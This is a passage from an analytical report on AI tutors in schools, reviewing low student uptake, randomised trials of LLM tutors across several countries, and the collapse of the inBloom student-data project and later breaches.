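Only 14.5% of pupils' messages to Khanmigo contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. About 39% were bare answers to its questions, 24% were clicks on suggested prompts, 13% were replies like "idk" or requests for the answer, and 9% had nothing to do with mathematics, such as requests for jokes or raps. The bare answers are hard to interpret, because even a cooperative pupil will give short answers to short questions.

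By then Khan Academy had already decided to rebuild the product. Its *Built in the Open* dates the decision to January 2025, and the new version went out to districts in the summer of 2026. Barshay (2026), in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, reports that Khanmigo now gives little more than a hint and some encouragement if a pupil asks for help before trying a problem. After a wrong answer, it appears automatically and offers to work through the problem. Schools can turn it off. Khan also plans to give pupils credit for using it, by counting a second attempt made with its help towards the correct answers they need.

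In *Khanmigo’s First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, Khan rejects the conclusion that AI tutoring failed. He says the first version changed learning less than many had hoped, but worked as its designers intended for the pupils who engaged with it. The usage data are consistent with this, but pupils who choose to discuss their mistakes with a tutor are probably unusually motivated, so their good conversations don't show what would happen if other pupils engaged too.

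On January 29, 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open by default, and Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils in Tennessee sent messages. Making the tutor more visible was apparently not enough. The redesigned tutor also steps in right after a mistake, and credit would give pupils a reason to respond. But pupils could learn to click through conversations just to collect the credit, which would raise usage without teaching them anything. Khan Academy says it is studying whether pupils can solve the next problem on their own, which is a much better test than the number of chats.

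### A lower bar in Arizona

A mathematics tutor called Goblins reached more pupils, at least by one measure. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports on its use by 6,000 middle-school pupils in Deer Valley, Arizona, during the 2025–26 school year. Teachers chose the problems and could upload their own. Pupils could type to the AI tutor, draw on a virtual whiteboard or talk to a cartoon version of their teacher, in English, Spanish or six other languages.

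The half of pupils who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on the year-end mathematics test than similar pupils who used Goblins less or not at all. If Goblins caused all of that difference, the average gain across the 6,000 pupils would be about 0.055 SD, more than five times the 0.01 SD in the earlier example. But the study was correlational, so pupils' motivation could explain some or all of the difference, as in the vendors' studies. Accelerate, the nonprofit that commissioned the study, hopes to fund a randomised trial.

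Goblins says on its website that two problems take about five minutes, and presents the result as if the practice had caused it. At that pace, fifty problems take about two hours, and a gain of 0.11 SD in that time would be more than ten times the gain per hour that researchers estimated for Khan Academy. A real effect is possible, because many of these pupils must have done more than the minimum, and ASSISTments produced gains in randomised trials from fairly small amounts of teacher-assigned homework. But some of the 0.11 SD, perhaps most of it, probably reflects which pupils did the work.

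Use also looks much worse against the more common standard of at least half an hour a week. Only 6% of the pupils spent that long on Goblins, close to Holt's 5%. A vendor can raise the share of pupils who meet its recommendation by recommending less, which is reasonable if two problems a week are enough to help, but a randomised trial would have to show that they are.

### Weighing the explanations

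**Easier chatbots** may have drawn pupils away from Khanmigo, but they can't explain the wider pattern, because Khan Academy published the study with the 4.7% figure in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out. Barshay reports that many Tennessee pupils tried to get the answer out of Khanmigo and largely stopped using it when it refused. ChatGPT would have given them the answer, but the trial did not track what pupils did on other websites, so it can't show that they switched.

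Some pupils don't know what to ask. A pupil who is lost in an algebra problem may not be able to say which step is confusing, and older programs often made this worse. Stacy Marple, a researcher at WestEd, told Holt about a seventh grader whose program required her to "isolate the variable" using "the principles of equivalency and inverse operations". The girl clicked each answer in turn. She told Marple she didn't really understand the question, and she had no way to look up the words in the program. In another classroom, pupils avoided the explanatory videos because they lost points for watching them.

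An AI tutor can explain what "isolate" means, and Khanmigo's suggested prompts meant pupils didn't have to phrase a question themselves. Most pupils still didn't use the help, so confusion about what to ask can only be part of the explanation. Oreopoulos and Low put more weight on motivation, because working through a mistake takes effort now, while the benefit is distant and uncertain. For a pupil who just wants to finish the session, guessing again is quicker than answering a tutor's questions.

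The evidence for protected time is stronger, at least for practice. Korbey (2025) describes teachers who must cover more than two dozen standards a year and have little time left for practising skills. In a trial in India, supervised sessions at school raised Khan Academy use from 7.2 to 47.4 minutes a week, and mathematics scores rose by almost half an SD over 31 weeks (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, 2026, *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*). The Overdeck Family Foundation reports a smaller gain in a large Texas district that was testing Zearn. The program had no effect in the first year, but scores rose by about 0.11 SD in the second, when the district required teachers to use it for three lessons a week.

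Scheduling sessions does not guarantee that they happen. In the reading trials, nearly half of the children working alone never logged on, even though they had scheduled time. In Tennessee, the daily sessions should have totalled more than two hours a week, but cancellations, tests and absences helped cut actual practice to about half an hour.

Someone has to notice when a session doesn't happen or a pupil sits through it doing nothing. Supervision probably mattered in India for this reason, but the trial changed both the time and the supervision, so it can't separate their effects. *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* compared an autumn in which 635 pupils had only AI tutoring software with a spring in which they also had human tutors, and estimated that time on task rose by 25% with the tutors. That increase is useful for pupils who already practise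 regularly, but it adds only thirty seconds a week for a child who averages two minutes.

Tennessee's pupils had a regular slot and a teacher in the room, and they did practise. A teacher can see from across the room when a pupil has stopped working, but it is much harder to see when a pupil who is still answering questions has just got one wrong and closed the chat window.

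## What have trials of LLM tutors found so far?

As of October 2025, Stanford researchers had found no high-quality trial of how AI tools affect pupils' learning in American schools. Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 800 papers for *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, and only 20 offered strong causal evidence from a randomised trial or a similarly careful design.

Much of the research involved adults, and some experiments lasted less than an hour. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) lists typical examples. In one, 572 students at the University of Nottingham had a 15-minute lesson in Esperanto and about 20 minutes of practice. In another, 187 dental students in Wuhan had a week of training, some with ChatGPT-3.5 and some without. These experiments can test whether a chatbot helps someone learn a small amount of new material,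 but that is very different from a 12-year-old using a tutor for a whole school year.

Better evidence has appeared since. In several larger trials, students with AI scored roughly 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations higher on later tests. In two others they did worse. American pupils took part in the Tennessee and reading-tutor trials, but they used the AI so little that the results provide almost no evidence of how well it teaches.

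### Practice with a chatbot, then an exam without it

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024) gave nearly a thousand high-school pupils in Turkey access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Some pupils got "GPT Base", which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and others got "GPT Tutor", which had extra instructions meant to protect learning. A comparison group practised without AI. The researchers set up both tools. The experiment had only four sessions, according to a World Bank paper about a later programme in Nigeria (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, 2025).

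During practice, pupils using GPT Base earned grades 48% higher than pupils without AI, and pupils using GPT Tutor earned grades 127% higher. When the researchers then took the AI away, pupils who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than pupils who had never had it. These percentages are relative, so if the pupils without AI had averaged 30 out of 100 both times, the GPT Base pupils would have averaged about 44 in practice and 25 on their own.

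Students had a chatbot's help during practice but not on the later test, so only the test measured what they had learned. A school that looked only at the practice grades would have called GPT Base a success. Across the strongest studies, Fesler and colleagues also found that students did better while they had the AI, but results were mixed once they worked without it.

GPT Tutor's safeguards removed most of the harm. Its users' practice grades more than doubled, but Bastani and colleagues don't report that these students did better than the comparison group on the later test. Preventing harm is useful, but a school buying a tutor presumably wants its students to learn more than they would without it.

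Restricting access does not always help. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) ran an experiment with 334 university students preparing for an exam that rewarded good results. Some students had only a textbook, while others had an AI tutor, either from the start or only after some reading on their own. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 SD, and students who had it from the start did significantly better than those who had to wait.

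The two experiments don't really conflict, since Fischer and colleagues delayed the AI's help, while GPT Tutor changed its content. The university students also had a reason to understand the material, whereas a pupil with a page of practice problems may just want to finish it. "Guardrails" can mean either restriction, so a vendor who advertises them should be able to say which kind the product has.

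### One lesson at Harvard

The largest gains came from an introductory physics course at Harvard. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Greg Kestin and colleagues compared an AI tutor with classes in which students work on problems together while the lecturer gives feedback, a tougher comparison than an ordinary lecture. An earlier version, *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, describes 194 students who each took one lesson with the AI tutor and one in class. In a conference abstract, Miller and Kestin put the learning gains at close to one standard deviation.

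Kestin's team built the tutor, PS2 Pal, for this course. According to KQED, Kestin gave it the feedback notes he planned to use in class, and students worked on the same activities. The tutor also had instructions to encourage students to try a problem before it revealed the answer. So the AI was delivering a lesson that an experienced teacher had already worked out, and a general chatbot might do much worse.

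Each student had only one AI lesson, so the researchers could test only what that lesson covered. This probably inflated the effect, as in Bloom's tutoring experiments. Harvard physics students are also probably better at studying alone than most 13-year-olds. The result is good evidence that an AI tutor can teach a well-prepared lesson to capable adults, but it doesn't reliably predict what a school would gain.

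### Teacher-led sessions in Nigeria and Sierra Leone

The World Bank's programme ran in nine public schools in Benin City, Nigeria, in June and July 2024. Pupils aged about 15 could sign up for after-school English sessions, and 52% of those eligible did. A lottery decided who got a place. The winners worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that ran on GPT-4, in 90-minute sessions twice a week for six weeks. Teachers gave them an opening prompt that set the chatbot up as a tutor, then walked around the room to keep the pairs on task. The Mastercard Foundation provided funding.

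The winners, including those who missed sessions, scored 0.23 SD higher in English than the losers. Average attendance was 72%. The paper's headline figure of 0.31 SD comes from a test that also covered AI and digital skills, which only the winners had been practising. The gain of 0.21 SD on the schools' regular English exam is more persuasive, because that exam covered the whole year's work and not just the topics in the sessions. San Martin and Sajid (2025), in a World Bank review of *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, reran the team's code and reproduced every table and figure. That check rules out calculation errors but not problems with the study's design.

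The main problem is that the winners also got up to 18 extra hours of supervised English. As with Mindspark in Delhi, some of the gain may come from the extra time and the teachers, and the trial can't separate their effects from the chatbot's.

De Simone and colleagues also project that a full year of sessions would raise scores by 1.2 to 2.2 SD, a range that includes Bloom's two sigmas. They base this on an estimated gain of 0.031 SD for each day a pupil attended. Schools shouldn't plan around this projection, because later sessions may well teach less than earlier ones, and pupils who attended more often were probably keener.

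Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes an experiment in Sierra Leone that tested an AI tutor without giving pupils extra lesson time. It involved 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes at 12 junior secondary schools. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose half the classes to use Guided Learning, the tutoring feature in Google's Gemini chatbot. These classes used it in half of their normal mathematics lessons, or 90 minutes a week, for eight weeks. The teacher introduced the topic, set pairs of pupils to work with Gemini, led a discussion and summed up. Teachers of the other classes got the same training but taught as usual.

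Pupils in the Gemini classes ended up 0.258 standard deviations ahead, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true effect could be negligible or very large. Google built the product and ran the trial with its partner Fab AI, but hired another organisation, Oxford MeasurEd, to write and score the tests. Oxford MeasurEd scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. About 19% of the enrolled pupils are missing from the main results. According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, these losses were unrelated to whether a pupil's class had Gemini.

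Google and Fab AI equate the 0.258 SD gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra progress. The figure is so large because pupils in low- and middle-income countries typically learn little in a school year. Accelerate, the nonprofit behind the Goblins study, treats 0.11 SD as about three months of learning for American pupils, according to Barshay. On that scale, the gain would be about seven months, which would still be an excellent result for eight weeks' work if it held up in American schools.

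The classes also used Gemini far more than most pupils use school software. About 69% of pupils reached the full 12 hours, and the average was around 15 hours. Google's researchers had expected much less because voluntary take-up of new tools tends to stay near 5%, but this use was not really voluntary, since teachers ran the sessions in class. Pupils also stayed on task, with 97.4% of messages in conversations about the lesson and only 5% of conversations focused on getting direct answers.

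In both countries, stronger pupils gained more. In Sierra Leone, each extra SD in a pupil's starting score added 0.195 SD to the effect, so a pupil one SD above average would gain roughly 0.45 SD, compared with about 0.06 SD for a pupil one SD below average. This is a concern for schools that want an AI tutor to help pupils catch up.

### AI that advises a teacher or tutor

An AI can also help the adult who is teaching. Tutor CoPilot, built by a team at Stanford, gives suggestions to human tutors during mathematics sessions. In an American trial that De Simone and colleagues summarise, researchers gave it to randomly chosen tutors, whose students were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic. The gain is modest, but a school that already pays for tutors could get it without asking pupils to do anything differently.

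This trial is consistent with the Stanford review's finding of a gap in American schools, because the review classifies tools for tutors as tools for educators. Fesler and colleagues conclude that regular AI feedback can improve tutors' teaching and their students' results, especially when the tutors are inexperienced or have low ratings.

FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds* describes an experiment in which pupils felt less motivated when their teachers had an AI teaching assistant. The drop was largest among pupils whose teachers had been weaker to begin with, and these pupils also scored lower on standardised final exams.

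The difference may come from what each tool replaces. Tutor CoPilot offers advice while the tutor is talking to the student, so the tutor has to judge the advice and put it into words. A general assistant can write the whole lesson plan, and a weak teacher may then understand the lesson less well than if they had planned it themselves. Neither trial tested this explanation directly. Still, "keeping a teacher involved" is too vague to count as a safeguard if the AI does most of the teacher's thinking.

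### Opposite results at American universities

In autumn 2025, the University of Maryland tested a study assistant it had built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The assistant drew on each course's materials, such as slides and video transcripts. According to Barshay, the university wanted to study it before offering it to all 40,000 students. The researchers recruited 30 professors and 2,379 undergraduates, and randomly chose 15 of the professors to add the assistant to their courses.

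In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues estimate that access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.29 SD across all the courses, though this estimate is not statistically significant by the usual standard. When they compared sections of the same course, the estimated drop was 0.37 SD. Recorded participation in online course activities, such as quizzes and discussions, fell by 0.90 SD. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to attend college.

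But Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever opened the assistant, and about 40% of those used it for only one session. If it harmed only the students who used it, their scores would have had to fall by nearly 2 SD on average to lower the overall mean by 0.29 SD. A drop that large would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 3rd, and it is hard to believe that one or two sessions with a chatbot could cause it.

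The assistant might have affected even students who never opened it, because they had other AI tools and a professor who added an official one may have made them feel freer to use ChatGPT for coursework. Differences between the professors could also explain some of the result. Students do fewer online quizzes when their professor sets fewer, and final grades depend on how each professor marks. With only 15 professors in each group, chance could have left the groups uneven. So the trial is rather weak evidence that access to AI lowers grades.

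It is also a weak test of tutoring, because the assistant explained things directly by default. The assistant had a setting that guided students towards an answer, but only two professors were using it at the end of term. Nearly three-quarters of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and 0.7% were for feedback on their own work. Jennifer King Rice, the university's provost and a co-author of the paper, said, "We don't have clear findings from the study" (Palmer, 2026, *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*). The university has sensibly held off on a wider launch.

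*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) found gains in a much larger trial, with 42 instructors and 7,200 students, mostly in applied mathematical subjects such as statistics and data analysis. Each instructor designed AI tools for their own class. These included tutors that set practice questions, coaches that asked students to explain their reasoning, and role-plays with simulated clients. The researchers then randomly assigned classes to use the tools straight away or wait a term.

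Students with the tools scored 0.26 to 0.32 SD higher, depending on whether the researchers compared class averages or individual students. Students took the exams in person under supervision, so they could not get help from AI. The researchers also compared each class with earlier terms of the same course under the same instructor. This largely keeps differences in how strictly instructors mark from affecting the result, which makes it more convincing than Maryland's.

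The learning results still call for some caution. They cover 44 of the 67 class terms in the experiment. The researchers dropped ten because students could have used AI in the exams, a rule they had not registered in advance. The rule makes sense, but unplanned exclusions always leave some possibility that a result is due to chance. They also dropped two classes whose instructors hadn't properly carried out their plans, though analyses that included those classes gave similar results.

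The instructors who taught the courses also designed the tools, so a tool might prepare students especially well for its designer's exam. In a survey, 49% of the students who commented on what they valued mentioned practice and exam preparation. A Google team helped the researchers develop a platform on which instructors could build their tools.

Not every tutor built for a particular course has worked. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of GenAI Tutors on Student Learning* tested a tutor that used course materials with students in an introductory marketing course, and found no significant difference in performance, interest or confidence.

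### What the successful trials had in common

| Trial | Students | AI and length of use | Main result | Who built or funded it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | Nearly 1,000 high-school pupils | GPT-4, four sessions | 17% lower on a later test with the plain chatbot; harm mostly gone with safeguards | Researchers, using OpenAI's model |
| Harvard | 194 physics students | PS2 Pal, one lesson | Gains approaching 1 SD | The researchers |
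| Nigeria | Pupils aged about 15 in nine schools | Microsoft Copilot with GPT-4, six weeks | 0.23 SD higher in English | World Bank programme with Mastercard Foundation support |
| Sierra Leone | 1,763 pupils in grades 7 and 8 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, then 3.0 Pro, eight weeks | 0.258 SD higher in mathematics | Google, with Fab AI |
| Maryland | 2,379 undergraduates | GPT-4o assistant, one semester | Grades 0.29 SD lower (not significant) | The university |
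| 19 universities | 7,200 students | Instructors' own tools, at least one term | 0.26 to 0.32 SD higher on exams | Instructors, some using a platform developed with Google |

The Harvard tutor, the Nigerian prompts and Guided Learning all included **safeguards against giving answers**. Most of the instructors in the 19-university trial also made students attempt a problem or explain their reasoning first. Only the Turkish experiment randomly assigned pupils to a tutor with safeguards or one without. It is strong evidence that an unrestricted chatbot can harm learning when pupils use it for practice. The evidence that safeguards produce gains is weaker, because the other trials combined them with better lessons and more supervision.

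Teachers also decided what the AI was for. In Sierra Leone, teachers wrote the opening questions and led the discussion afterwards, and at the 19 universities they designed the tools. At Maryland, professors could choose materials and settings, but most left the assistant in its default mode. NSSA concludes that the results of AI-led tutoring depend as much on how teachers or parents fit it into a child's work as on the software. This matches the record of ASSISTments, in which teachers chose the problems and went over the results.

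The school trials with large gains gave pupils a set time to use the AI. Pupils in Nigeria and Sierra Leone used it in scheduled sessions with a teacher present. In Ghana, pupils who had a phone for an hour a week to use a mathematics tutor gained 0.36 SD, according to De Simone and colleagues. University students may need less structure. In the 19-university trial, average exam scores rose even though use was uneven. One instructor reported that some students used the AI a lot and the rest used it once.

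No trial has yet removed these features one at a time, so a school can't tell which it could safely drop. If a district buys the software without the lesson plans and the timetable, it will be using a setup that these trials did not test.

Many of the favourable results also come from developers testing their own products. Those results aren't necessarily wrong. Google paid for outside testing, and Maryland published unfavourable results about its own product. The World Bank had an interest in promoting a programme, but it wasn't selling a chatbot. Still, a vendor with several disappointing trials has little reason to publicise them, so the published average is probably somewhat too high.

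### Which results would better models change?

Many of these trials used models that are now well out of date. GPT-4 came out in 2023, and current models are far better at mathematics. The objection that AI tutors give wrong answers is now much weaker for ordinary schoolwork, though critics often cite errors from older models.

GPT-4's errors probably affected the Turkish results. GPT Base raised practice grades much less than GPT Tutor did, which would be odd if pupils were copying correct answers. Most likely, GPT-4 got many of the problems wrong. With a current model, the same pupils would probably get excellent practice grades. But they would still have done little of the thinking themselves, so there's no obvious reason they would do better once the AI was gone.

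Better accuracy should let AI tutors cover more subjects. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes an experiment with 274 people in which ChatGPT's mathematics hints worked about as well as those written by human tutors. The researchers predicted that AI could produce effective tutors in any subject where it scores highly on tests. But in the 19-university trial, one instructor never released a tool because its answers weren't accurate enough and there was no time to fix it. Another kept rewriting the instructions, but the AI still gave away answers to discussion questions. Stronger models should reduce both problems.

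LLM tutors should also get better at diagnosing pupils' mistakes, since this takes some of the reasoning that newer models do better. A tutor that can tell whether a pupil has misread the question or misunderstood fractions can give a more useful hint. But a model that can solve a problem may still fail to identify why a particular child got it wrong. None of the large trials measured diagnosis separately, so how much it would add to test scores is still a guess.

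Studies so far show little sign that a better model automatically produces more learning. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* pooled many studies and found no significant difference between model versions, even though GPT-4 clearly reasons better than GPT-3.5. The researchers suggest that the learning tasks rarely needed the newer model's extra ability. This is weak evidence about today's models, because the studies differed in many other ways and the models they compared are old. In the last three weeks of a trial in Sierra Leone, Google switched all the Gemini classes from Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.0 Pro at once, so the trial can't show which version taught better.

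Copying will probably get worse as models improve. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Cosyn and Kurd-Misto (2026) used ten years of data from ALEKS, a mathematics program sold by their employer, McGraw Hill. They compared word problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with interactive graph problems, which are harder to copy into one. After ChatGPT came out, time spent on the word problems fell by 31.3% among high-school students, 26.9% among college students and 9.0% among middle-schoolers, with no detectable change among fifth-graders.

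The study did not randomly assign anyone to use AI, but the comparison with graph problems makes other explanations less likely. As AI gets better at reading and operating a screen, graph problems will do less to prevent pupils from using it for answers. Even if a school's own tutor withholds answers, pupils can open another chatbot.

A stronger model also doesn't help pupils who never log in. At Maryland, 85% of students with access never used the assistant. Better voices or livelier conversation might attract some of them, but the high use in Sierra Leone came from teachers who put the AI into their lessons, which a school could do with the models it already has.

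Google and Fab AI write that larger gains for the pupils who are furthest behind "will not come for free" from improving an AI tutor's accuracy, explanations or personalisation. They suspect that the main barriers are motivation, reading ability and digital skills. A pupil who struggles to read the tutor's explanation won't get much from a more accurate one, though a tutor that speaks might help.

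Better models also change what a school should compare a tutor with. In the Turkish trial, the comparison group practised without AI. Many pupils now have a capable chatbot at home for free, so a school that doesn't buy a tutor won't necessarily keep AI out of their homework. Even if pupils learned no more with an AI tutor than by working alone, the tutor could still be worth having if it replaced a chatbot that did their homework for them. Pupils would have to switch from that chatbot first, and it was hard to get pupils to talk to Khanmigo at all.

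## How did student data projects lose parents' trust?

A school data project can collapse before anyone finds out whether it helps pupils. The best-known American example is inBloom, a nonprofit set up to store pupils' records for whole states. It announced its closure in April 2014, about a year after its launch. Parents opposed it because they couldn't see what their children would gain, had no way to refuse and distrusted the companies involved. There was no known breach or sale of the data. Since then, hackers have stolen millions of pupils' records from other companies that schools rely on. AI tutors make the problem worse because they can store what a child says as well as the child's grades.

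### What inBloom offered

American districts keep attendance, test scores and special education records in separate programs that often can't exchange data. According to *InBloom’s Collapse Shines Spotlight on Data-Sharing Challenges* (Herold, 2014), staff usually worked around this by downloading pupils' details from each program, arranging them in spreadsheets and uploading them to a vendor. This could take weeks, wasn't secure, and had to be repeated for every new vendor.

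inBloom would replace all that with one encrypted online store. As Madda (2014) explains in *Where inBloom Wilted*, a district would upload whatever records it already collected. If the district then approved a vendor's application, that application could draw on the records through a standard connection. Teachers would see the results on a single screen, and a small software company would no longer need a separate link to every district's system. inBloom itself could not decide who saw the data.

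*The Legacy of inBloom* (Bulger, McCormick and Pitcan, 2017) is the fullest inside account. It draws on interviews with 18 people, most of whom had worked for inBloom, its funders, vendors or school systems. The study's publisher, the research institute Data & Society, had received money from Microsoft and the Gates Foundation, and McCormick had worked for a contractor on a related New York project. The study is therefore a better guide to the views of inBloom's backers than to those of its opponents.

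The Gates Foundation contributed $83.3 million in 2011, and money from the Carnegie Corporation of New York brought the total to $100 million. The education software company Wireless Generation developed the early design, drawing on ARIS, an $80 million data system it had worked on with IBM for New York City's schools. In 2012 a city audit found that many teachers and principals were not using ARIS fully, and that the city had no good way to tell whether it helped pupils.

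inBloom's chief executive, Iwan Streichenberger, told Bulger and colleagues that he was used to launching a small product and expanding it later. But the project had already made promises to states, and many of those states' plans depended on Race to the Top, a $4.35 billion federal grant programme with its own deadlines. Vendors were also unlikely to rebuild their products for a store that held only a few districts' data. So inBloom launched with Bill Gates on stage at a Texas education conference in March 2013, before it had any schools that could show what it was good for.

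### From nine states to none

inBloom began 2013 with nine partner states, which together had more than 11 million pupils. This made it look bigger than it was. Kamisar (2014), in *InBloom Sputters Amid Concerns About Privacy of Student Data*, found that Delaware, Georgia and Kentucky had only been observers and never made concrete plans to use it.

Louisiana was the first to pull out of inBloom, in April 2013, after reports that its school records identified pupils by Social Security number and that those numbers had gone to inBloom. *Gates $100M Philanthropic Venture inBloom Dies after Parents Say No Way* (Nonprofit Quarterly, 2014) states that parents found the numbers were in the database, but inBloom said its policy was not to store them. If the numbers were there, Louisiana's own officials had probably uploaded them, and encryption wouldn't have corrected that mistake.

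The only pilot district in North Carolina left the project in August. Jefferson County, Colorado, followed in November after voters elected a school board majority that opposed it. The district's superintendent, Cynthia Stevenson, said that the critics were not a majority of parents. Chicago opted out because it could manage its data itself, not because of privacy.

New York was different because the state had signed up on behalf of nearly all its districts and tied some federal grant money to taking part. Around 40 districts asked to leave anyway. The New York City teachers' union and 50 members of the state Assembly opposed the plan, and a group of parents sued. A judge dismissed the lawsuit in February 2014, but the legislature ended the project a few weeks later with a clause in the state budget.

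That clause became section 2-c of the state's education law (New York State Senate, *Release of student information to certain entities*). It bars the state education department from giving pupils' information to any company that collects it to supply data dashboards, even with the names removed. The department also had to arrange for the deletion of data it had already handed over. The section does not stop a district from hiring its own vendor. inBloom announced its closure on April 21.

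### Why parents objected

Opponents of inBloom had no breach to cite. Bulger and colleagues describe none, and *Autopsy of inBloom Sparks Old Debates About Sharing Student Data* (Herold, 2017) reports supporters' frustration that talk of potential harm had derailed the project without evidence of actual harm.

inBloom's supporters had little evidence of its benefits. Tom Dunn, who handled communications for New York's education department, recalled repeatedly asking in meetings what the system did and how it would help a particular teacher or parent. The project's web page on personalised learning cited a single study, Benjamin Bloom's "The 2 Sigma Problem". Parents knew their children's records would move to a new organisation, but nobody could tell them what they would get in return.

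Parents also could not opt out of inBloom, according to WNYC's *Sun Sets on Controversial Student Data Project inBloom* (2014). Even local officials had limited control. When the superintendent in Pearl River, New York, asked inBloom to delete the records of the district's 2,700 pupils, inBloom refused because its agreement was with the state. About 150 people attended a public meeting on inBloom in New York City in April 2013, but nobody from inBloom or the Gates Foundation came.

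The companies involved added to parents' distrust. Rupert Murdoch's News Corp had bought 90% of Wireless Generation in 2010, shortly before a scandal over phone hacking by its British journalists. inBloom also aimed much of its launch at software companies. Bill Fitzgerald, a former teacher who followed the project closely, told Madda that this fed the belief that inBloom existed only to pass pupils' data to corporations. Parents also heard some false claims, such as that vendors were paying inBloom for the data.

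inBloom's database had more than 400 fields, including "foster parent", "father's significant other" and "leaving school as a victim of a serious violent incident". Districts could leave fields blank, but a parent reading the list could reasonably take it as a plan to collect this information, since designers don't usually build fields they expect nobody to use. inBloom's privacy policy also stated that it "cannot guarantee the security of the information stored". That statement is honest, and many software companies include one like it in their terms, but it was poor reassurance for a parent who had just read the list of fields.

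The timing was also bad. Edward Snowden revealed the US government's mass collection of phone records in June 2013, and the retailer Target lost data on up to 70 million customers later that year. When parents raised worries about privacy and security, inBloom's staff tended to reply with legal or technical details. Jefferson County explained the project much better, using videos and teachers who spoke in favour of it, but its board still voted to leave. Clearer communication would probably have helped, but it might not have been enough.

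Several people in the Data & Society study likened inBloom's opponents to the anti-vaccination movement. Leonie Haimson, the New York parent advocate who led the campaign, objected strongly. The comparison seems unfair, because vaccines have overwhelming evidence behind them and inBloom had no evidence that it would improve anyone's learning. Haimson told Herold that opponents wanted to see such evidence before schools shared data on a large scale.

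### Would inBloom have been safer?

inBloom's defenders make a reasonable case that it would have protected records better than most schools did. Rob Curtin, a Microsoft executive, said it had better security and more control over access than most districts at the time. Streichenberger made the same argument in his closing letter. School contracts of the period were often very weak. TeachPrivacy, a privacy blog, describes a set of them in which none specifically banned the sale of children's information and only one required the vendor to tell the district about a breach.

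But a central store also lets a hacker steal far more at once, as Haimson warned in 2014. Suppose 100 districts each hold 10,000 pupils' records and each has a 2% chance of a breach in a given year. On average, hackers would steal 20,000 records a year. If one store held all million records and had a 1% chance of a breach, the average would fall to 10,000, but a single breach could expose a million children. Both sides could therefore be right about inBloom, and a parent who cares most about avoiding the worst case might still prefer that districts keep the records separately.

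Closing inBloom didn't stop pupils' records from being brought together. Douglas Levin, who led an association of state education technology directors, found it ironic that parents had probably opened the way for more private companies to control pupils' data. In 2014, Herold listed some alternatives to inBloom, including Clever, which passed only class lists between schools and vendors and did not store them, and PowerSchool, which about 4,500 districts already used to manage pupils' records.

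Supporters also expected researchers to benefit from comparable data across many districts, but inBloom closed too soon to show whether they would have. A year later, Education Next's *Behind the Headline* (2015) summarised an article in which Susan Dynarski argued that some of the privacy bills that followed were so broad that they could stop people using student data to find out what works in schools. Such bills could prevent research like the studies of low software use, which relied on pupils' usage records.

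### Laws against selling data

In response, 35 states passed 73 student privacy laws between 2013 and December 2016, according to THE Journal's *New Report Explains Student Privacy under SOPIPA and Similar Regs* (2016). Technology companies also started a voluntary privacy pledge. inBloom was one of several causes, since Snowden's leaks and the data breaches at retailers had also made privacy a popular subject for legislators.

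The most influential law was California's Student Online Personal Information Protection Act (SOPIPA), which passed in 2014 and took effect in 2016. It applies directly to companies, so it protects pupils even if their district has signed a bad contract. It bans companies from using information from the service to target advertising. According to a summary by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, it also bans them from selling pupils' information and from building profiles of pupils for anything except school purposes. Thirty-three states had introduced their own versions by the end of 2016.

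According to LegiScan's *Bill Text*, the original SOPIPA covers only services that a company designed and marketed for schools and knows are used mainly by schools. An AI tutor such as Khanmigo appears to qualify, but a general chatbot that a pupil opens at home probably doesn't, even if the pupil types in the same things.

New York passed a broader law, section 2-d, alongside its ban on inBloom. The law took effect in April 2015, according to *Data Privacy* (Akinyemi, 2017), a memo from the state education department's chief privacy officer. Neither districts nor vendors may sell pupils' information or use it for marketing (Parent Coalition for Student Privacy, *New York Education Law Section 2D*, 2020). Districts must also minimize the information they collect and send, and any use of it must benefit pupils.

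The bans on selling student data and using it to target adverts addressed a real risk, as federal regulators' later case against the learning platform Edmodo showed. But in the largest incidents since then, the data was stolen, and a company can obey those bans while leaving its records poorly protected.

### The thefts that followed

Hackers and companies often give very different figures for the size of a breach. Hackers who want a ransom have a strong incentive to exaggerate, and a company may not know the full extent for months.

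| Company | When the breach happened | Figures from companies or regulators | Hackers' claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illuminate Education | Late 2021 to early 2022 | 10.1 million students | None reported |
| PowerSchool | December 2024 | About 5.2 million people in Canada, including 3.86 million in Ontario | More than 60 million students and 10 million teachers |
| Instructure (Canvas) | Spring 2026 | Names, email addresses, student ID numbers and messages; no total by May 8 | 275 million people at nearly 9,000 institutions |

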